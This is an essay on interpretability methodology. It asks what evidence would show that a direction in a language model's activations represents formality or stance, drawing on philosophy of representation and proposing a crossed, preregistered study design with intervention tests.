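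A formality direction faces what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a friend texts, "Notice is hereby given that the undersigned has eaten your biscuits." If the projection is high for such jokes as well as for real legal notices, the direction carries good information about whether a text is "formal or mock-formal", and the statistics give no basis for counting the response to the joke as an error.

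### What the main standards add

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding sets three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

Harding's test for use ablates information about one property, leaves other properties intact, and checks whether the model then does worse in the expected way. Without information about grammatical number, a model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities after "the man with the children". If it switched to "was", the ablation would have changed something other than number. Removing information about formality should bring the probabilities of "purchase" and "buy" closer together without changing the topic.

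In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the printer's. Its owner uses the information about the streets to find the way but doesn't use the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Similarly, a formality direction may carry information about a letter's date or its writer's profession without representing either.

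A causal role still doesn't settle what a state is about. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a frog whose brain states might happen to have distances between them that match the distances between asteroids, though asteroids have nothing to do with the frog's success. Williams applies to language models the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, which ties content to whatever explains success at a task. The process that produced the behaviour, such as evolution or learning, sets the standard of success. Frogs snap at small black flying things because these have usually been flies, so a frog that catches a small black pellet in flight has failed.

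For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting formal words after formal text, so a direction could well have acquired the function of tracking formality. Showing this would require evidence that the direction improves the model's predictions by tracking formality.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for a more specific kind of representation, a belief. The readings should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. They should also be coherent, so that a claim and its negation get opposite readings and a paraphrase gets the same one. They should be uniform across subjects, and the model should use the representation. A representation can meet some of these requirements and fail others. In earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein, probes for truth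 that were over 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences.

Coherence has to be adapted to apply to tone. Adding "not" should reverse a truth reading but barely change a formality reading, since "Penguins cannot fly" is about as formal as "Penguins can fly". Coherence is also a weaker check on a tone direction than on a truth direction, because logic determines the truth of "A and B" from the truth of its parts, but no rule determines how formal a letter is if it begins "We regret the delay" and ends "soz".

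| Requirement | What it asks of a formality direction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Information, or accuracy | It separates new prompts of known formality | One direction ranked 18 of 20 human-written pairs correctly |
| Coherence | Rewording that keeps the register keeps the projection | Little |
| Uniformity | It works across subjects, genres and languages | Good for stories written by language models |
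| Use | Changing the projection changes the register and little else | Clear effects from steering, but with very large pushes |
| Misrepresentation | A wrong reading leads to a matching mistake | Apparently none |

### A misrepresentation test

Harding explains how to look for such a mistake. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher alters the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping their outputs for other properties roughly the same, and checks whether BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

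The text about the biscuits allows the same test for formality. If an assistant model replies with a solemn paragraph on resolving disputes over shared food, it may have represented the writer as formal and serious, or it may have represented the text as a joke and still replied badly.

Before testing a formality direction on mock-formal texts, researchers have to decide what it is supposed to represent. A high projection is correct if the direction is supposed to represent formal wording, and an error only if it is supposed to represent how formal the writer is being with the reader. People who know the relationship between writer and reader can label a few hundred of these texts for how formal the writer is being.

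When the model misses a joke, the researchers lower the projection to a value typical of casual prompts and let the model reply again. Harding measures whether such a change moves a probe towards the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the true label is certain, this reduces to

$$D=-\ln P_{\text{probe}}(\text{true label}\mid\mathbf{a})$$

If a probe gives the text a 10% chance of being casual before the correction and a 90% chance after it, *D* falls from 2.30 to 0.11. The correction should also leave the outputs of probes for topic, sentiment and length roughly unchanged.

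Lowering the projection could make any reply sound more casual, whether or not the model had misread the text. The researchers should therefore score the reply's content rather than its tone, for example by checking whether it still treats the biscuits as a real dispute. The same change should also make the model worse at recognising that genuine legal notices are serious.

| Projection for the joke | Original reply | Reply after the correction | Likely explanation |
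|---|---|---|---|
| High | Misses the joke | Gets the joke | The model misrepresented the writer's formality |
| High | Misses the joke | Still misses it | The mistake arises elsewhere |
| High | Gets the joke | No correction needed | The direction tracks wording, and the model recognises the joke by other means |
| Low | Misses the joke | No correction possible | The reading was right, and later processing went wrong |

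A similar test for warmth or sentiment could use sarcasm, for example the matched sincere and sarcastic quotations from *Emo-H2A*. If a model misread the sarcastic version as sincere, its activations would project positively onto the direction, and it might reply with congratulations to a sarcastic complaint about a broken boiler.

Yetman doesn't require that a representation be able to misrepresent, because someone can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A driver who keeps to the highways does just as well with a map that gets only the highways right, and someone who reads a perfect map upside down will keep getting lost. These examples are a good reason not to infer misrepresentation from a bad reply alone, which is why the test includes a correction. They are a weaker reason to drop the possibility of error, because "formal or mock-formal" would then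 be as good a description of the content as "formal".

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum discussion, gives two accounts of what makes a representation wrong. The first, like Shea's, appeals to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it stops, and an activation might have the function of indicating horses even when a cow at night triggers it. A commenter rejects this account and appeals to predictions instead, arguing that someone who mistakes the cow for a horse is wrong because they expect to see a horse when a torch lights it up.

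The commenter's standard suits language models because their basic output is a prediction. A model that interprets the biscuit notice as serious should assign a low probability to the recipient's actual answer, "you monster". Researchers with real message histories could measure that probability before and after the correction, without anyone judging a reply. They would still need genuine notices as a control, since the correction may raise the probability of every casual answer.

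### Formal, long-worded or businesslike?

A direction might pass this test and still represent something other than formality. In ordinary text, formal prompts are more often about business, and longer words tend to follow them. "Formal", "business genre" and "likely to be followed by long words" may therefore fit the same data. Unusual texts can separate them:

| Text | Formal | Long words likely to follow | Business |
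|---|---|---|---|
| "We ask that you do not smoke in the chapel." | Yes | No | No |
| "gonna rerun the electrophoresis tomorrow lol" | No | Yes | No |
| "hey can u pay that bill by fri" | No | No | Yes |

If only the request about smoking has a high projection, the direction is not simply tracking business or word length. This is evidence about which inputs produce a high projection, but the model might still use the direction mainly to choose longer words.

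Williams proposes an intervention to determine which of two correspondences a model uses. A model that answers questions about capitals might rely on which city is the capital of which country, or on which names occur together in text. These patterns differ in cases such as Australia, which probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". The intervention would adjust the activations to match each pattern more closely in turn, to see which adjustment helps the model more in answering the questions.

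For formality, researchers could give each prompt two scores, one from human ratings of its formality and one for the typical length of the words that follow similar vocabulary. They would need to estimate word length from other texts, because using the prompt's actual continuation would give the model part of the answer. They would then shift the projections towards one set of scores and, separately, towards the other, moving the activations equally far each time. If the model uses the direction as a measure of formality, shifting towards the formality ratings should improve its predictions more.

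What counts as "help" depends on the model's training. Williams argues that a model trained only on next-token prediction succeeds by giving probable continuations, while one tuned on human feedback can also have the task of giving appropriate answers. The same change in activations could therefore count as help in a base model but not in an assistant, or the reverse.

Changes to a model's activations that harm its performance may be more informative than changes that improve it. Williams describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues on two models' internal coordinates for cities. Pushing a city's activation away from its correct coordinates clearly reduced the models' accuracy at naming the city's country. Pushing it closer helped much less, perhaps because the models were already near their best. The experiment tested only the geographical pattern, so it couldn't show whether a pattern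 of word co-occurrence would have mattered more.

Any such series of tests will leave some ambiguity. Herrmann and Levinstein note that on any usable set of true and false statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. Formality likewise coincides with being what educated readers of English would call formal. More varied prompts can rule out particular alternatives, but any finite set will leave some other property that matches formality on every prompt. Considering function doesn't remove the ambiguity either, since the frog's tongue could be aimed at flies or at nutritious objects.

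How much this matters depends on how someone wants to use the direction. If two descriptions predict the same projections and the same effects of every intervention, choosing between them adds nothing to the explanation of the model's behaviour. The choice matters when their predictions differ. For example, a direction that tracks the judgement of educated English readers could misclassify the formality of letters from a community with its own forms of courtesy, while a direction that tracks formality by that community's standards would not.

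A model trained to predict the next word may also represent how formal a writer is being, because that helps it predict. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the sceptical argument that such a model can represent only which words are likely, since a system's goal doesn't determine the means it uses. Evolution favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps.

### Whose formality?

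A single prompt can involve several people's tone. Suppose a user writes, "lol my landlord says 'We regret to inform you that your lease will not be renewed', can you write back for me". The user is casual, the landlord is formal, and the assistant's letter should probably be formal too. A high projection onto a formality direction might reflect the landlord's tone, the tone of the upcoming letter, or just formal words nearby.

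A crossed design can separate them. Let *W*, *Q* and *R* stand for the writer, the quoted speaker and the reply the situation calls for, each +1 if formal and −1 if casual. With all eight combinations equally common, researchers can fit

$$\text{projection}=c+wW+qQ+rR$$

and each weight is half the difference between the average projections for formal and casual versions. Instructions such as "reply formally" would name the property under test, so it is better to vary the recipient, for example a court or the user's sister. The weights may also change from token to token. Emotion vectors in Claude followed whatever emotion was relevant at the current token instead of staying with one character. If formality behaves similarly, *q* should be largest inside the quotation and *r* just before the reply.

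The result bears on what kind of content the direction has. A high projection at the end of the landlord's sentence could be a description, "this speaker is formal", which may be false. A high projection just before the reply may work more like an instruction to write formally, which the model can fail to follow but which is neither true nor false. Yetman explicitly limits his conditions to descriptive representations, so they wouldn't cover a direction that only sets the tone of the reply.

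This also affects where to measure in the biscuit test. A model that correctly classifies the friend's text as a joke might answer with a mock summons, so the projection just before the reply could be high even without a misclassification. Measuring at the end of the friend's text reduces this problem, though the activations there could already reflect planning for the reply.

### Is this content meaning?

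A direction that meets all the standards for representation might still lack meaning in a fuller sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial way.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, according to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). In their thought experiment, as Williams retells it, an octopus listens in on telegraph messages between two people on separate islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then impersonates one of them. It can send sensible messages about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and has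 no way to connect the signal to one.

One reply is that people refer to many things they have never encountered, such as the Andromeda galaxy, because they belong to a community that uses the name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that models may inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that people who pick up a name intend to use it as others do, and that a model may have no such intention. The two sides then disagree about what it takes to belong to a linguistic community, and probes cannot settle that question.

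Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning need not depend on reference. On their view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text is a good source for those relations. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that perception doesn't directly ground even in humans. Formality might get part of its meaning from its relations to deference, distance, legal documents and words like "hereby".

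Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something besides consistency must pick out the one that fits our world. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that illustrates the difficulty. They showed a GPT model 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then gave it codes from another part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the pairings, so that each code had a wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. With random pairings, it was 13%. The model had evidently learned something about the structure of colour, but that structure fitted both the real pairings and the rotated ones.

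The best reply for the relational view is to include relations that extend beyond the model, which Harding calls "long-armed" roles. A direction would then get its content partly from the messages that activate it and the replies it produces, which would rule out a rotated interpretation. A defender who counts only internal relations has to specify which ones matter, since angles between directions depend on the choice of coordinates.

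Coelho Mollo and Millière require two links between an internal state and the world. The state must carry information about something because of a causal connection to it, and a history of learning or selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They argue that some text-only models can meet both conditions, particularly after training on human feedback, which can reward an answer for being true or appropriate.

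To weaken the intuition behind the octopus thought experiment, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict those recordings. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but its contact with the world would be no more direct. They conclude that the two differ in how much information about the world they receive, and that rich sensory data alone does not connect a representation to its object.

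*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the possibility that models could be just as successful without this kind of grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the relevant kind of grounding is a link to the world, but considers the problem unsolved. Williams's interventions offer Coelho Mollo and Millière a partial reply, because these interventions would test whether a model's success depends on its match with the world or only with word statistics. The answer could well differ between directions.

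On a more deflationary view, researchers may supply the meaning of a direction labelled "formal", since they choose the prompts, the labels and the direction's name. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) asks whether a thermometer represents temperature in itself or only for someone who reads it. A participant in the forum discussion argues similarly that Wikipedia misrepresents the world only through its readers.

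The best reply is that researchers' choices don't determine the results of their experiments. If swapping a projection turns "buy" into "purchase", it will do so whatever anyone calls the direction. Labels can also turn out to be wrong, as the first labels for the Othello network did. A deflationist can accept both points and still say that "formal" is only the most useful name for a pattern. Herrmann and Levinstein concede part of this view, since one of their reasons for requiring uniformity is that it makes a representation useful to the people studying the model.

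### Why tone is a special case

Most of this debate concerns words that refer to things and sentences that can be true or false, and tone is neither. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that replacing "dog" with "cur" adds contempt without changing whether a sentence is true. He called this difference colouring and distinguished it from the thought the sentence expresses.

The philosopher David Kaplan later proposed that an expressive word like "oops" has conditions for correct use instead of conditions for truth. Saying "oops" is correct, roughly, when the speaker has just seen a minor mishap. The linguist Christopher Potts stressed that negating a sentence usually leaves its expressive meaning unchanged. Someone who says "The damn dog isn't barking" denies that the dog is barking, but still expresses annoyance. Negation also leaves a sentence's formality unchanged, so the coherence requirement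 for truth doesn't apply to formality.

Tone has no truth value, but a model's representation of tone can be true or false, so the misrepresentation test makes sense here. The word "cur" expresses contempt, whereas an internal state that marks the writer as contemptuous describes the writer, and that description may be wrong if the writer is quoting someone or joking.

The octopus argument has less force for tone. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, but it has encountered plenty of formal and casual messages, and formal wording is a property of the messages themselves. The gap between the world and word statistics is also narrower. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and most people go on writing "Warsaw" for a while. The facts would have changed while the text stayed the same. If people began to use "kind regards" as an insult, however, the change would be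 largely in how they write to each other. Bender and Koller's objection still applies in full to stance, because being against a motorway is an attitude to something outside the text.

Wording is only part of tone, however. If a woman who normally signs her messages to her husband with kisses writes "Dear Mr Cohen, I note that you will again be late", the formality probably expresses anger. The same sentence from a stranger could be routine. A direction that gave both messages the same high projection could measure formal wording very well. To represent what the formality expresses, the model would also need to use information about the couple. Even then, a relational theorist and a follower of Bender and Koller would disagree about whether a model can learn what such coldness is from text alone.

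## What would a convincing study with groups of prompts look like?

One independent researcher tested whether GPT-2 represents political controversy, using twenty prompts such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". There were five prompts in each of four groups: politically controversial, morally controversial, neutral and abstract, and neutral and concrete. The most likely next words did not distinguish the groups, and all the activations were very similar. After the researcher subtracted the average activation, some grouping appeared at the last layer, but it mainly separated abstract, social subjects from concrete, physical ones.

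At most, this result suggests that the centred activations of these twenty prompts group by how abstract the subject is. The researcher reported no comparison with shuffled labels, although there are 184,756 ways to label ten of the twenty prompts controversial. The result also isn't evidence that GPT-2 lacks a controversy direction. Similarities between whole activations mostly reflect the directions in which prompts vary most, and controversy could lie along one in which they vary less. The design couldn't separate controversy from abstractness, because only the neutral prompts were deliberately divided into abstract and concrete.

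Another researcher looked for a fear direction in GPT-2 with 40 pairs of situations that contained no emotion words. One pair contrasted being alone in a parking garage at midnight with being alone in a living room at sunset. The difference in means separated ten held-out pairs with no overlap at any of the twelve layers. If the pairs are independent, a meaningless direction would rank all ten correctly only once in 1,024 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The effect sizes are puzzling, though. The group means were 1.50 to 1.86 standard deviations apart, and bell-shaped groups that close would overlap, with an AUC of about 0.86 to 0.91.)

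The researcher then steered the model on one prompt, about reading a roommate's private messages. A small push towards fear turned the text towards romantic betrayal. Larger pushes produced repetitive text about being confused and then angry, and pushes away from fear made the text incoherent. The study didn't compare these effects with those of random pushes, so they are not evidence that the model uses a fear direction. The study does support the claim that GPT-2's activations separate new frightening situations from calm ones of the same kind. As the researcher acknowledged, the direction might track threat or arousal instead of fear.

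### Eight prompts on each of 60 topics

A study that could support stronger claims about formality and stance might start with 60 proposals. The left tends to favour 20 of them, the right tends to favour another 20, and the remaining 20, such as open-plan offices, don't divide left and right, so being in favour of a proposal doesn't coincide with being left-wing. Each proposal gets eight prompts, one for each combination of two tones, two stances and two wordings, for a total of 480.

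| Tone and wording | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request | I would urge the council to retain the new bus lanes. | I would urge the council to remove the new bus lanes. |
| Formal opinion | In my view, the new bus lanes have proved beneficial. | In my view, the new bus lanes have proved harmful. |
| Casual request | hey, can you guys keep the new bus lanes. | hey, can you guys scrap the new bus lanes. |
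| Casual opinion | honestly the new bus lanes are great. | honestly the new bus lanes are rubbish. |

Prompts on other topics should use different phrases, or the direction might track the phrase "I would urge" rather than tone or stance. Readers who don't know the labels should check that each prompt has the intended tone and stance. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score how much machine-written rewrites had changed each of six aspects of a text. When the rewrite was meant to change tone, tone changed most in 93.5% of cases. The intended aspect changed most in 64% of cases for perspective and only 26% for structure. Tone seems fairly easy to change on its own, but stance may be harder.

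The researcher uses 30 topics to compute the directions, 12 to choose the layer and 18 for the final test, and keeps all eight prompts on a topic in the same set. Choosing the layer on separate topics avoids inflating the final test score. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, picked the layer with the highest AUC on their test data and reported that same AUC, which they acknowledge is optimistic.

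The final test has 144 prompts but only 18 independent topics, so treating every prompt as independent would overstate the evidence. Psychologists have known this kind of mistake since 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes it as ignoring how much individual words and sentences vary, which can lead researchers to mistake a finding about a few sentences for a finding about language. To avoid this, the researcher can compute an AUC within each topic by comparing each of its four formal prompts with each of its four casual ones, which gives 16 comparisons, and then average over topics. If the AUC varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.05.

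### Two directions and an interaction

Averaging the activations over topics and wordings leaves four cell averages, one for each combination of tone and stance. Let *x* be 1 for formal and −1 for casual, and *y* be 1 for and −1 against. Each cell average is then

$$\mathbf{m}_{xy}=\mathbf{g}+x\,\mathbf{t}+y\,\mathbf{s}+xy\,\mathbf{i}$$

where **g** is the overall average, **t** the effect of tone, **s** the effect of stance, and **i** their interaction, meaning whatever is specific to a combination. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split activations in the same way into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class and a part for the combination, such as "walk" as a verb.

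To find each effect, one adds the cells where its sign is positive, subtracts the others and divides by four. This table uses invented activations of three numbers:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, for (F+) | cell average | (8, 7, 5) |
| Formal, against (F−) | cell average | (6, 3, 1) |
| Casual, for (C+) | cell average | (2, 5, 3) |
| Casual, against (C−) | cell average | (4, 1, 3) |
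| Tone effect **t** | (F+ + F− − C+ − C−) / 4 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Stance effect **s** | (F+ − F− + C+ − C−) / 4 | (0, 2, 1) |
| Interaction **i** | (F+ − F− − C+ + C−) / 4 | (1, 0, 1) |

The usual difference in means between formal and casual prompts is 2**t**. Since **t** and **s** have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.4, changing a prompt's stance moves its projection onto the tone direction 40% as far as changing its tone does. Because of the interaction, the shift from "against" to "for" also depends on tone. It is (2, 4, 4) in formal prompts and (−2, 4, 0) in casual ones, and these two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.45.

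Noise makes every effect look larger than it is. With 240 fitting prompts, 4,096 dimensions and noise of variance 1 on each axis, an interaction that is truly zero would have an estimated squared length of about 17 on average. Houghton and colleagues avoid this by estimating each effect separately from two halves of the data and taking the dot product of the two estimates, which averages zero for pure noise. The researcher here would split the fitting topics into two sets of 15.

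Even a real interaction in the activations doesn't imply that tone and stance interact in the text. Houghton and colleagues found an interaction in all six language models they tested, and it grew across layers. But when they trained small networks on artificial languages that contained no interaction, the non-linear networks often represented a small one anyway.

### Five claims and the evidence each needs

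The claims below run roughly from the least demanding to the most. The wording is for formality in an imaginary model M.

| Claim | Result that would refute it | Careful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | On new topics, the AUC is below a threshold set in advance | "At layer 14 of M, a linear read-out separates formal from casual messages on new topics." |
| Specific to the concept | The projection follows stance, length or another property when that property conflicts with formality | "The read-out follows formality rather than the other properties we varied." |
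| Stable across contexts | Directions from different wordings or stances agree much less than directions from two halves of the same context | "Much the same direction works for requests and opinions, and for support and opposition." |
| Used by the model | Swapping the projection changes replies no more than control swaps do | "Changing this projection within its normal range changes how formal M's replies are." |
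| Able to misrepresent | Correcting a wrong reading does not correct the matching mistake | "M treated some joking writers as formal, and correcting the projection corrected its replies." |

The order isn't strict. A model might use a direction in business letters that doesn't exist in chat, which would support the claim that the model uses the direction but not the claim that the direction is stable. But misrepresentation in this sense requires that the model use the direction.

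The fear study met the standard for **readable** on its own kind of prompt. A formality study would also have to do better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, repeating the whole search over layers for each shuffle. Failure would be evidence against a linear read-out of formality at the layer tested, but the information could still be present in another form.

A convincing study would show that each direction is specific to one property, as *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) does. It crossed two properties of moral texts, their framing (rules or consequences) and their polarity. In a Qwen model, projections onto the framing direction had a correlation of 0.90 with framing and 0.03 with polarity. For the polarity direction, the correlations were 0.86 with polarity and 0.02 with framing. These figures come from the training examples, so they are probably somewhat inflated, but probes for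 both properties also classified every test example correctly.

To show that a direction is specific to tone or stance, a study must also test it against properties that the main design leaves out. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) did this for directions said to represent correctness, safety and social bias. It proposes that these directions instead track how the model spreads probability over its possible answers. Probing and steering worked as expected when the labels agreed with those probabilities, weakened as the gaps in probability shrank, and reversed when the labels and probabilities conflicted. The equivalent test for formality would use casual texts full of long words and formal texts full of short ones, and for stance it is the target swap.

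With eight prompts per topic, the researcher can test whether the tone direction is stable by computing it from requests alone and testing it on opinions, or by computing it from supportive messages and testing it on opposing ones. Since all 480 prompts are short messages, a claim about letters or chat would need further prompts, preferably by a different author. *Representation Without Control* (2026) fitted a direction to 756 matched pairs of prompts, then tested it unchanged on other prompts, including 40 pairs written by a different model, DeepSeek.

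A study with only two tones can't show whether formality is a graded scale. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists properties that a linear direction might have, from weakest to strongest, and ranks forming a graded scale as stronger than working across contexts. Adding a neutral version of every prompt would test for a graded scale, but it would require 240 more prompts.

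A convincing study would also test whether the model uses the direction. Every test topic has matched formal and casual prompts, so the researcher can swap their projections onto the tone direction. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a useful standard for such tests. The direction must make the target more probable relative to a control, the control's own direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither. Varying tone and stance independently allows an even clearer test, because the tone direction should change the formality of a reply without changing the side it takes, and the stance direction should do the reverse.

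The best direction for reading a concept from activations may not be the best one for intervening on the model. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. A sensible study would therefore read with a noise-corrected classifier, intervene with the difference in means, and state both choices beforehand.

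Even a successful intervention may not reveal how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike any that arise naturally. Some of these interventions, like the one in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, act through a normally dormant pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) says that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason. The table's wording for use therefore describes what happens when the projection changes, without claiming that this is how the model normally produces formality.

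Testing whether a direction can misrepresent tone requires extra texts, because none of the 480 writers is joking. The study could add texts such as mock-legal notices between friends, with genuine notices as controls. A test for stance could use sarcastic praise, such as "Oh good, another bus lane."

### What to settle before seeing the results

Even with fixed prompts, a researcher who tries 32 layers, three choices of token and four ways of computing a direction has 384 directions to choose from. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows the danger of having so many choices with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. The cost of each version limits this kind of search with human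 subjects, but running another version with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies.

Her remedy is to publish the plan first. It should give the exact model version, every prompt word for word, the rules for excluding outputs, the main outcome and the criterion for success. It should also disclose the pilot work, including how many prompts the researcher tried before choosing these. For the formality study, the plan would also give the split of topics, the token, the candidate layers and the method for each direction.

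If a language model scores the replies, the plan should also specify that model and its instructions in advance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) cites a replication of 37 text-labelling tasks in which about 31% of hypothesis tests led to a wrong conclusion, depending on how the researchers had set up the model. Having a second model and people score a sample of the replies would show whether the main result depends on the scoring model.

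The decision rule can include verdicts other than success and failure. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) fixed four possible verdicts in advance. A prediction is corroborated if the whole confidence interval lies above a chosen threshold, falsified if it all lies below, inconclusive if it straddles the threshold, and undefined if the data don't allow the comparison. With a threshold of 0.75 for AUC, an interval of 0.80 to 0.90 would corroborate readability, 0.55 to 0.65 would falsify it, and 0.70 to 0.80 would be inconclusive. If readers couldn't agree on which prompts were formal, the verdict would be undefined.

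Richards predicted that a measure of how activation space twists would be larger in planes built from meaningful features than in control planes, but it was about 25% smaller. Because the rule for judging the prediction was already public, he had to report it as false, and he didn't claim that meaning reduces twisting. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) goes further by fixing templates for its claims in advance, with a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. The careful wordings in the table above could serve as such templates.

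### What the study costs, and what a smaller one can omit

Testing the claims about reading takes little computing. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the last-token activations for all 480 prompts take up about 126 megabytes. Checking the prompts takes longer. If three readers judge both the tone and the stance of every prompt, they make 2,880 judgements, which at 15 seconds each takes 12 hours in total.

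Interventions take more work because the model has to write replies and someone has to score them. Testing four directions (tone, stance, shuffled labels and random) at five strengths, with four replies for each of 18 topics, produces 1,440 replies. To map side effects fully, Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 replies per model, each scored on 67 behaviours.

An author who claims only a correlation can leave out all the interventions, the scoring of replies and the mock-formal texts. To test readability alone, the author could also drop stance as a factor and use 240 prompts, but then couldn't tell whether the direction works equally well for praise and complaints. The topic split, the shuffled labels and the varied wordings are still necessary, because without them the correlation may hold only for the prompts that produced it.

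### Does a claim need causal evidence to generalise?

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many findings about models fail to carry over to new conditions because the claims go beyond the evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question: what goes together, what happens on average after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't support the next, so they would object to a study that stopped at correlation.

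They also require that the evidence rule out rival explanations. In one of their examples, a direction could be labelled either "honesty" or "formality" because the honest texts in the study are also the more formal ones.

Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking, and found that the wording of 53.5% could imply more than the method supported. The figure was 47.0% under a more lenient coding and 41.9% when they reran the main rating model with one fixed prompt. They stress that this measures wording, not whether the findings are true.

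The figure also depends on what "encodes" means. Under the raters' instructions, "the model encodes X" is the most demanding kind of claim, so a paper that describes a probe result this way counts as overstating its evidence by two levels. But in the checklist for other researchers, published in the same paper as those instructions, "X encodes Y" is a claim about association, which a probe can support. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by writing "can be read from" or by defining "encodes".

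A claim that a model uses a direction does need causal evidence. But a researcher can test whether a direction still reveals tone or stance on new topics by trying new topics, without altering any activations. The crossed design is still causal in one respect, because the researcher sets the tone of each message while holding its topic and stance fixed. The example of honesty and formality supports this kind of intervention on the prompts instead of the model.

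Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about claims of the third kind, which they call largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and one projection changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. The rerun shows directly whether this reply would have been different. It is harder to establish that the change altered only the model's representation of formality.

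Causal results don't necessarily generalise better, either. Nguyen and colleagues steered models to mention hints planted in questions. In Gemma 3 12B, steering raised the share of replies that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on one question set but only 6 on another, and in the 4-billion-parameter version the share hardly changed. Across four kinds of hint, the effect of steering was unrelated to how accurately a probe could predict whether the model would mention the hint.

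Sadeghi and Becker found a similar weakness when they transferred directions between models. The probes, which provide correlational evidence, kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. The differences in means, which were tested causally by steering, kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance.

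Some researchers judge methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. They are right, and the same condition applies to interventions. An intervention that makes replies more formal on 18 topics may do so by making them longer, in which case it would fail when the model has to be brief. Testing it on requests for one-sentence replies would show whether the effect depends on length.
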